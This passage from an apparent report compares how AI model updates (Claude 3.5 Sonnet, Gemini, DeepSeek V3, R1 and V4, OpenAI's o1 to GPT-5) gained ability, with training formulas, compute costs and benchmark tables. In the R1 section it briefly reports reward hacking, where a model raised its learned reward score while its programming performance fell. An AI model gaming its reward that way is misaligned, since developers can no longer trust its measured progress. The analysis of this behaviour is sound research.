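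People who chatted with both snapshots hardly noticed the improvement in coding. They preferred the October version in only 52% of coding comparisons, compared with 61% for work with documents. This is probably because their coding requests were short, and the June snapshot already solved 92% of the short problems in HumanEval. A large gain in ability can therefore have little effect on preference votes, while a change that adds no ability can still win them.

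After the update, the model wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless requests in one set of real conversations, down from 11.0%, but it correctly refused only 89.2% of toxic ones, down from 96.4%.

On the same day, Anthropic released a new ability called computer use. The model looks at screenshots and sends back mouse movements, clicks and typing, which the developer's software carries out. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, it succeeded 14.9% of the time from screenshots alone, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system and about 72% for people. When Anthropic raised the limit from 15 steps to 50 and improved the prompt, the score rose to 22.0% without new weights, a gain as large as Claude's lead over the next-best system.

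### What outside testers found

The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October snapshot before its release and found a smaller improvement in software engineering than Anthropic had (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In the UK institute's tests, the success rate rose from 64% to 66%, while GPT-4o's August snapshot scored 48%.

One task accounts for most of the difference. The British figure is an average over six groups of tasks. One of them involved building a fake Anthropic service that steals access keys, and success on it fell from 50% to 20%. Without it, the average rises from 66% to 75%. A model might well decline such a task, but the institutes do not say whether refusals caused the fall.

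General reasoning improved much more, from 29% to 47%, though about three-quarters of that gain came from two of the six groups. In one, where the model had to work out whether activities were profitable, success rose from 30% to 87% over 30 attempts. The American institute tested the models on nine machine-learning problems, using a scale where 0% was the starting solution and 100% was the best human result. The average score rose from 46% to 57%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

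METR's results also depended on how it set up the agent. In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's Beth Barnes described tasks that gave an agent eight hours on a GPU. The two Claude snapshots did about equally well when each spent the eight hours on a single attempt. When METR split the time into 30-minute attempts and kept the best one, both snapshots improved, and the October snapshot improved more.

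In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR also tried the October snapshot and GPT-4o on six real jobs from its own code. Claude got full marks on one job in all five attempts, while GPT-4o got none. On another, Claude scored 0.45 out of 1 and GPT-4o scored 0.35. Both got almost nothing on the remaining four.

METR's revised time-horizon figures of January 2026 omit both snapshots of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's time horizon is 9 minutes in METR's old evaluation software and 6 in the new, while that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, is just under an hour in both. The October snapshot presumably falls between the two models, but that range is too wide to calculate a rate of improvement for the update.

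### What Anthropic disclosed about the cause

Anthropic attributed the model's stronger results in its safety tests to "improvements in training and elicitation techniques", a phrase that could describe almost any update. Both snapshots have the same price, speed, and April 2024 training data cutoff, which suggests but doesn't prove that Anthropic kept the same base model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more specific a few months later, in a podcast interview quoted in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He said that most of the improvements in "3.6/3.7" came from post-training, and that a bigger base model was still to come. Claude 3.6 was a common nickname for the October snapshot. Interconnects compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which a team makes its car much faster by improving everything except the chassis and engine.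 It gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 while most of the pre-training stayed the same.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller model Anthropic announced on the same day, is further evidence that training for agent work mattered. It scored 40.6% on SWE-bench Verified, above the June Sonnet's 33.4%, but only 41.6% on GPQA Diamond, far below the June Sonnet's 59.4%. Anthropic had evidently found a way to raise coding-agent scores without a comparable rise in scientific knowledge and reasoning, and the new Sonnet very likely benefited from it.

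Anthropic has not disclosed what data it used, how much of the work was reinforcement learning or how much computation it took. Amodei said "most", so other causes may also have contributed. People also define post-training differently. Interconnects includes some late training on high-quality web text, which others would count as pre-training.

### Google's updates went both ways

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gained more in 2024 than Claude did with its October update. Flash rose from 122.5 to 130.4 between May and September, and both updates took 124 days. Flash's gain is also more certain, because the 90% intervals for its two scores don't overlap. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 127.2 to 132.7 over nearly the same months.

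Google's updates in 2025 brought less steady gains. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimated score dipped by 1.6 points in May and recovered in June. If the errors are independent, the change from March to May has a 90% interval of about −6 to +2 points, so the May snapshot was more likely worse than better, though an improvement is quite possible. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had estimated scores of 140.8 in April, 142.3 in May, 140.5 in June and 143.4 in September. Its score fell in June as 2.5 Pro's recovered, so even two models from the same company and generation did not improve at the same time.

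## DeepSeek V3 and V4: updates whose recipes were published

The Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download the weights of its main models and publishes reports on how it trained them. Its gains are easier to explain than those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because outsiders can often tell whether DeepSeek built a new base model or gave an old one more post-training.

The model name that developers request does not show whether an update uses a new base model. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), developers who requested *deepseek-chat* got an improved version of V2.5 on 10 December 2024 and V3, which had a new base model, 16 days later.

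DeepSeek described V3, R1 and V4 in detail, but for most of the updates in between, its change log contains scores and little information about training.

### From V3 to V3.2

The scores below come from Epoch AI, and the last column shows what DeepSeek changed.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6 to 135.6 | New base model |
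| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3 to 140.8 | Post-training only |
| V3, March update | 24 March 2025 | 137.1 | 134.0 to 138.7 | Very likely post-training only |
| R1, May update | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | 140.0 to 143.4 | Very likely post-training only |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | No score | | Extra pre-training, then post-training |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 145.0 | 142.5 to 146.8 | New attention mechanism |
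| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 144.8 to 147.7 | Not stated in the change log |

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains that much of the network consists of small subnetworks called experts, and that a router picks 8 of 256 for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek trained R1 and the finished V3 from the same base model, so the 6.6-point difference between them reflects different post-training. R1 also uses more inference compute because it is a reasoning model.

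There is only indirect evidence that the two spring updates used the original V3 base model. *Assembly of Experts* lists the March version of V3 among six models with the V3 architecture, but a developer can pre-train the same architecture more than once. The stronger evidence is that DeepSeek built V3.1 from the original V3 base model in August. It would be very unlikely to do that if it had made a better base model in the spring.

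V3.1 falls between an update and a new base model. DeepSeek continued pre-training the old base on another 839 billion tokens, about 6% of the original amount, mainly to help it handle longer documents. V3.1 also replaced both earlier lines with a single model that can either reason at length or answer directly. DeepSeek credits post-training for V3.1's better use of tools, but reports no result that separates its effect from that of the extra pre-training.

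V3.2-Exp then added sparse attention, in which the model uses only selected parts of the preceding text to generate each token. This reduces the computation needed to process long inputs. By September, DeepSeek had extended the pre-training, changed the architecture and done more post-training, so the 3-point rise since R1's May update can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

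In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first experimented with applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model without fine-tuning it beforehand. They called the result R1-Zero.

Their method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and software gives each one a reward $r_i$. The method then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

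$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

$A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets 4 of its 16 answers right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect on training. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. The training questions therefore have to be ones the model gets right only some of the time.

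Training adjusts the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over questions:

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The total increases when a good answer becomes more likely or a bad one less likely. The clip function removes the incentive to change a probability too far in one step. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, a loose limit that affects a good answer only once it has become 11 times as likely. The last term is a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

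An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. That network is usually about as large as the model, and the prediction is hard when the model may later correct what it has written. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average reward. In a test on a small model, carefully tuned PPO did nearly as well as GRPO, so GRPO's main advantage is that it saves the computation needed to train a second network.

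Software calculated the rewards for reasoning automatically, by comparing final answers in mathematics with known ones and running code against tests. It also checked that the model had put its reasoning and answer between the right markers, but it did not judge the reasoning. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. They also avoided scoring reasoning with a neural network, since a model can learn to raise its score without improving. They saw this happen when they trained R1 to be helpful, as the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell.

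### What the training achieved

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped.

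Memorised answers could explain some of the AIME result, because the competition took place before V3's training data ended in July 2024. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with the test questions, but this does not catch paraphrases. China's 2024 mathematics olympiad is a better test because it took place after the training data ended, and the gain there is just as large.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
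|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero would have made a poor assistant because its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, and it often didn't follow formatting instructions. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned the base model on those, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

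The extra stages made R1 far more pleasant to use, but it scored lower than R1-Zero on science questions and olympiad problems. R1 was only modestly better than V3 at fixing software. Guo and colleagues explain that they did little reinforcement learning on software tasks because the tests take a long time to run.

### The cost of R1 and the 25 days

Training R1 took much less computing time than training V3, the base model it started from. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the figure for V3, and Guo and colleagues give it for R1.

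| Stage | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 |
| R1-Zero reinforcement learning | 101,000 |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 |
| R1 training | 41,000 |

The last three rows add up to 147,000 hours, which is 5.5% of the time used for V3's pre-training and 29 times that used for V3's own post-training. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, R1 cost $294,000 and V3's pre-training $5.3 million. These figures leave out earlier research, including trial runs for R1 on a model with 30 billion weights.

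R1 came out 25 days after V3, so its 6.6-point lead would equal a rate of 96 points a year. As with ChatGPT and GPT-4, the launch dates are misleading, because DeepSeek had begun work on R1 well before it released V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes using a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning during post-training, so an early form of R1 already existed. Only the final training runs, which took 278 hours in all, or less than 12 days, would just about have fitted between the two launches.

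DeepSeek developed the two models together, and also used V3 to prepare R1's training data. V3 rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a more readable form and judged some of the answers that went into the data.

V3's training data runs to July 2024, so DeepSeek can't have finished the base model before then. That puts a rough upper limit of six months on the development time to R1's release. Over six months, 6.6 points would be about 13 points a year. This figure still doesn't isolate the effect of R1's training, because V3 already contained some of R1's reasoning. Without it, V3 would probably have scored lower and R1's lead would have been larger.

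### More accuracy and more tokens in 2025

The March update raised V3's score by 4.0 points in 88 days. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval runs from roughly 0 to 9. DeepSeek reported a rise from 39.6% to 59.4% on AIME and from 59.1% to 68.4% on GPQA. The update closed 60% of the ECI gap between V3 and January's R1, although DeepSeek still offered V3 as a model that answers directly. According to the change log, V3's writing now matched R1's style, which suggests that DeepSeek had used R1's answers in training.

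R1's own update in May added 2.2 points in 128 days, with an interval of about 0 to 5. The benchmark gains that DeepSeek published look more dramatic:

| Test | R1, January | R1, May |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| GPQA | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 63.5% | 73.3% |
| Aider (editing code) | 57.0% | 71.6% |

DeepLearning.AI's *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1* described the new version as approaching OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the index, the new version is close to Google's model, whose May snapshot scored 143.0, but 5 points behind o3.

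Some of the improvement probably came from longer answers. DeepSeek warned in the change log that the new R1 may use more tokens on complex reasoning. During R1-Zero's training, accuracy and length had risen together, most visibly when DeepSeek doubled the length limit. The new R1 made 58% fewer mistakes than its predecessor on AIME 2025, but users who pay by the token may also have paid more for each answer.

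A longer answer helps only if the model uses the space to check its work or try another approach, and reinforcement learning made that behaviour common in R1-Zero. The extra tokens are therefore not a separate cause of the gains. The published scores reflect both better weights and any extra inference compute the new version used.

Later updates show that models can improve without giving longer answers. DeepSeek reported that V3.1 answered in significantly less time than the May version of R1. In October 2026, an update to V4.1 Flash, a small model with a new architecture, shortened its outputs and raised its scores. Its score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from 36.8% to 42.6% in 37 days.

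### V4 and its summer updates

DeepSeek released previews of V4 Pro and V4 Flash on 24 April 2026, both with new base models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. Flash has 284 billion weights, uses 13 billion per token and trained on 32 trillion tokens. Multiplying the weights used per token by the number of training tokens gives a rough measure of training computation. By that measure, Pro's pre-training took about three times as much computation as V3's, and Flash's took about three-quarters as much as V3's.

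V4 also has a new attention design that reduces the computation needed for long reasoning. With a million tokens in context, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per new token as V3.2.

V4 Pro's preview scored 149.2 on the index, 2.8 points above V3.2. Its 13 August update scored 155.2, a gain of 5.9 points in 111 days. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for that gain is about 3 to 9 points, which makes it much more certain than the gains from most updates in 2023 and 2024. The rate of improvement was about 20 points a year, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's trend for the best reasoning models.

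DeepSeek wrote in its change log that the 31 July update to V4 Flash kept the preview's architecture and size and "was only re-post-trained". The updated model scored 154.4 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's table has no score for the Flash preview, but that model did worse than the Pro preview on all but one of the benchmarks DeepSeek published. If the Flash preview scored no higher than the Pro preview's 149.2, the update gained at least 5 points in 98 days from post-training alone.

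The evidence for V4 Pro is less direct. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, a copy of DeepSeek's model card, describes the new version as built on the preview's "model structure". DeepSeek attached a speculative decoding module, which speeds up answers by drafting several tokens ahead for the main model to check. In its release note, DeepSeek (2026) discusses agents, effort levels and prices. Neither document states that the base weights stayed the same.

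Pro's gains probably also came from post-training alone. DeepSeek had just improved Flash that way, and Pro's scores rose in a similar pattern. The short interval before Pro's update is only weak evidence for this, since V3's entire pre-training took less than two months.

Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* that the weights of both versions are public, so outsiders could investigate further by comparing them. A base model retrained from scratch would have entirely different weights, while post-training would leave most of them close to their old values. A moderate amount of extra pre-training would be harder to detect.

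Unsloth reproduces DeepSeek's scores for both models before and after their updates.

| Test | Flash, April | Flash, July | Pro, April | Pro, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 7.3% | 54.4% | 12.8% | 62.7% |
| CyberGym (cybersecurity) | 38.7% | 76.7% | 52.7% | 83.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 61.8% | 82.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 45.1% | 51.5% | 48.2% | 60.0% |
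| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 34.8% | 37.8% | 37.7% | 42.7% |

Both models improved most in agent work and least on exam questions answered without tools, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in October 2024. DeepSeek tested the updated models on coding tasks in its own new harness, and the model card doesn't make clear whether it retested the previews in the same way, so the harness may account for some of the largest jumps. It is unlikely to explain all the gains, because DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the updated Flash also overtook the Pro preview on independent tests.

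After both updates, Pro led Flash by less than a point on the index, although its pre-training used nearly four times as much computation. Pro's lead was larger on difficult tasks, such as DeepSWE and Humanity's Last Exam, so the overall score may not reflect the full benefit of a larger model.

V4's new base models may have contributed more than the 2.8 points between V3.2 and the Pro preview. In DeepSeek's internal tests, even Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks. As with GPT-4, the base model and the post-training may have reinforced each other. To measure this, DeepSeek would have to apply its summer post-training to V3.2's base model.

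### Learning from other models' outputs

A developer can also improve a model by training it on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. DeepSeek does this openly with answers from its own models. It used an R1-series model to improve V3, and it fine-tuned six small models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on R1's 800,000 examples. Those six models surpassed the versions that their original developers had trained to follow instructions.

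Distillation became central to V4. As *DeepSeek-V4* describes, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, using fine-tuning and GRPO. It then trained a single model to match them. This model, the student, writes its own answers, and training reduces the following quantity:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{student}}\big[\log P_{\text{student}}(y) - \log P_{\text{teacher}}(y)\big]$$

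The quantity is large when the student often writes text to which the specialist assigns a low probability. Because the comparison uses the student's own answers, training corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers does not train the student to recover from such mistakes.

When DeepSeek uses its own models as teachers, distillation moves ability from one of its models to another, but the company still had to create that ability. If it trained on answers from a competitor's model, it could gain abilities that someone else had paid to develop.

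Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened indirectly. They write that V3's pre-training data came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and V3's base model may have picked up knowledge from them. They add that DeepSeek did not deliberately include such text in the final phase of pre-training. Outsiders can't check the company's account because the data is not public.

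Such text can't easily explain R1's lead over V3, since both models have the same base. R1-Zero also didn't copy anyone's solutions during reinforcement learning, when it received only a reward for each of its own answers. But the web data could still have made that training more effective. Guo and colleagues suggest that the base model had seen a lot of written reasoning, so it could produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

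The later updates are harder to judge, because DeepSeek didn't disclose in the change log where their training examples came from. Stronger models were available throughout. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 when V3 launched with a score of 133.1, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5 two months before V4 Pro's August update. If DeepSeek learned from such models, its gains partly reflect how fast a follower can catch up, and they would slow as it ran out of better models to learn from.

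## From o1 to GPT-5: reinforcement learning compared with a larger base model

OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, four months before DeepSeek's R1. With o1-preview, a model's ability began to depend heavily on how much computation was used for reinforcement learning and for each answer, both of which had mattered much less before. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pre-training run but no training to reason at length. These models allow a rough comparison between reinforcement learning and a larger base model.

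| Model | Released | ECI | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (last 2024 snapshot) | November 2024 | 129.4 | More post-training |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | Training to reason at length |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Finished version of o1-preview |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | Much larger pre-training run |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | About ten times o1's reinforcement learning, plus tools |
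| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | More post-training, probably on a smaller base than GPT-4.5's |

### What changed in September 2024

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the training only in outline. Reinforcement learning improved the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The model learned to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into easier ones and switch approach when stuck. OpenAI showed users only a summary of this reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

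The main evidence is two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, the high-school mathematics competition, one plotted against the computation used for reinforcement learning and the other against the computation used while answering. In both, accuracy rises by roughly the same amount each time computation is multiplied by a given factor. OpenAI left the numbers off the computation axes.

It did publish scores for a single attempt at each question:

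| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

From GPT-4o to o1, accuracy rose by 33 points in physics but only 8 in biology, perhaps because reasoning at length helps more with derivations than with facts the model doesn't know. OpenAI's trainers strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

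OpenAI released o1 in December, but by September it already had a version with the scores in the last column. The 6.9 points between o1-preview and o1 therefore can't be treated as three months of progress, even if OpenAI kept improving o1 before releasing it.

### What ten times more inference compute bought

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the slopes of the two lines. He used a later version of the charts, whose labelled axes confirmed that each chart covers a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, more inference compute raised o1's accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase and 9 for each doubling.

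A straight line can't continue past 100%, so the full curve is presumably S-shaped. If it is logistic, like the curves behind the ECI and the time horizon, the odds of a correct answer rise from 1 to 4 at the start of the range to 4 to 1 at the end. A hundredfold increase multiplies the odds by 16, and a tenfold increase multiplies them by 4:

$$\text{odds of a correct answer} = \tfrac{1}{4} \times 4^{\log_{10} k}$$

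Here $k$ is inference compute divided by the starting amount. Suppose that at the start, an answer costs one cent and accuracy is 20%.

| Cost per answer | Accuracy | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 20% | |
| $0.10 | 50% | 30 points |
| $1 | 80% | 30 points |
| $10 | 94% | 14 points |
| $100 | 98.5% | 4 points |

The first 30 points cost 9 cents, and the next 30 cost 90 cents. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that OpenAI's logarithmic axis hides this increase, because steady progress along the line requires exponentially rising costs. Researchers had already found a similar straight line by running ordinary models up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping the best answer. The shape of OpenAI's chart is therefore weak evidence that o1 does anything more sophisticated than repeated guessing.

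OpenAI's other results are better evidence. Voting over 64 attempts at each AIME question raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, far below o1's 74.4% on a single attempt. Voting raised o1's score more, to 83.3%. Using a trained network to select from 1,000 attempts raised o1's score to 93%.

The benefit of extra attempts also depends on how well the system chooses among them. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants could submit 50 solutions per problem. It scored 213 points when software chose the submissions, partly by running tests, and would have averaged 156 if they had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

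More inference compute can also make progress between two models look faster than it was. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of 88% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, compared with 32% for o1. But as Forethought points out, the highest o3 setting used more than a thousand times as much inference compute as the lowest o1 setting. That o3 setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would do one for $3. OpenAI had also fine-tuned o3 for the benchmark, and no two of the published results for o1 and o3 used the same amount of inference compute.

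Forethought estimated that costs would fall by a factor of about 4 a year, so the high-compute result would take some five years to become economical. That was probably too pessimistic, since Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, which would shorten the wait to between three and a little over four years. For instance, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months.

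### How much reasoning training was worth

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the compute-equivalent gain from this kind of training. Epoch AI fitted an S-curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's models to their pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train each model.

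The range is wide because Epoch AI had few models to fit, some of which may have seen the test questions in training, and had to guess which models shared a base. The curve also counts gains from better methods that arrived at the same time as gains from pre-training compute. This overstates the effect of compute, so the estimated gain is probably too small. All three benchmarks consist of mathematics or science questions with definite answers, where reasoning helps most. Across the wider set of benchmarks for which it had suitable pairs, Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth. Reasoning helped very little with guessing where a photograph was taken or with writing fiction.

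The estimate also combines two causes, since reasoning models are trained differently and write much longer answers. To separate them, Epoch AI compared the October 2024 snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. Assuming that Claude 3.7 is the older model with reasoning training added, the training and the extended reasoning contributed about equally. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each accounts for a factor of about 3.

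Ord drew a different conclusion from Epoch AI's data. When he compared the models at the same answer length, Claude 3.7 was only slightly better than Claude 3.5. Most of the gain came from using about 30 times as many tokens. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Claude 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even without extended reasoning. Epoch AI attributes the gain from that extra length to training, while Ord attributes it to inference.

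Ord's comparison is more useful for a customer with a fixed budget. But training made the longer answers worth paying for, so crediting it with only the small gain at equal length understates its importance. The same problem arose in dividing GPT-4's improvement between its base model and its post-training, because each change made the other more valuable.

### From o1 to o3

o3 scored 4.4 points higher than o1 on the ECI and came out four months later. OpenAI (2025) said that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". The tenfold increase almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* notes that OpenAI's chart includes an early o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's training compute and an AIME score of about 25%. A model with so little computation in total, including pre-training,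 would hardly have been able to do the competition at all.

Increasing reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy less than increasing inference compute by the same factor. By Ord's reading, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 points per tenfold increase. The chart for o3 shows nearly the same slope, rising from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase. Ord's rule of thumb is that going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute but only 100 times more inference compute. The slopes he reports imply reinforcement learning factors of roughly 4,000 for o1 and 7,000 for o3, which are still far higher than the factor of 100 for inference.

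By this estimate, using ten times as much reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as using three times as much inference compute. Ord checked this against OpenAI's charts and found that o3 could match o1's accuracy with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. That would be consistent with another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, although OpenAI has not disclosed one.

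o3 was therefore a real improvement at equal cost, but OpenAI had changed more than the amount of training. It also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to search the web, run code or examine an image. Outside experts found 20% fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's on difficult practical tasks. Nothing OpenAI published separates the contribution of tools from that of more reinforcement learning.

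### GPT-4.5 as a test of scale

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even the low ends of both ranges work out to 86 million GPU hours, about 32 times what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, about 8 points above GPT-4o's November snapshot. o1 had beaten the same snapshot by 13 points with only a small addition to its training compute. A month after GPT-4.5's release, DeepSeek's update to V3 scored 137.1. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, which were 30 and 15 times its prices for GPT-4o. It removed GPT-4.5 from its API that July, less than five months after launch.

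Scaling up pre-training still produced a better model in GPT-4.5, although many people concluded that it had stopped working. GPT-4.5 scored 8.8 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4o, which had launched nine and a half months earlier, in May 2024. That is a gain of about 11 points a year, well above the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the best non-reasoning models. GPT-4.5 was disappointing mainly because o1 had arrived first and was cheaper to train.

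Comparing GPT-4.5 with o1 also leaves out the most important case, a model with a base as large as GPT-4.5's and as much reinforcement learning as o1 had. Without a score for that model, it's impossible to tell how much the two improvements would have raised performance when combined.

There is good reason to expect reinforcement learning and a larger base model to make each other more effective. Reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used for R1 learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails. Suppose a small base model solves a hard problem 1% of the time and a larger one 5% of the time. In 16 attempts, the small model has a 15% chance of finding at least one solution and the larger model a 56% chance. The larger model could therefore learn from many hard problems that the smaller one would fail on every attempt. Each of its attempts also takes more compute, so the larger base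 isn't automatically the better use of a fixed amount of compute.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people in the industry also thought claims that scaling was over were premature. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead".

### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute

GPT-5 scored 12.4 points higher than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained it with less computation. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop, since OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion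 in 2025.

In Epoch AI's explanation, developers had typically spent a hundredth as much on post-training as on pre-training. Once reasoning methods made post-training more productive, tripling post-training spending improved performance at least as much as tripling pre-training spending. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

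That illustration assumes that reasoning training is worth a tenfold increase in pre-training, Epoch AI's own rough estimate from August. It shows how OpenAI could have saved computation, but it isn't independent evidence that OpenAI did.

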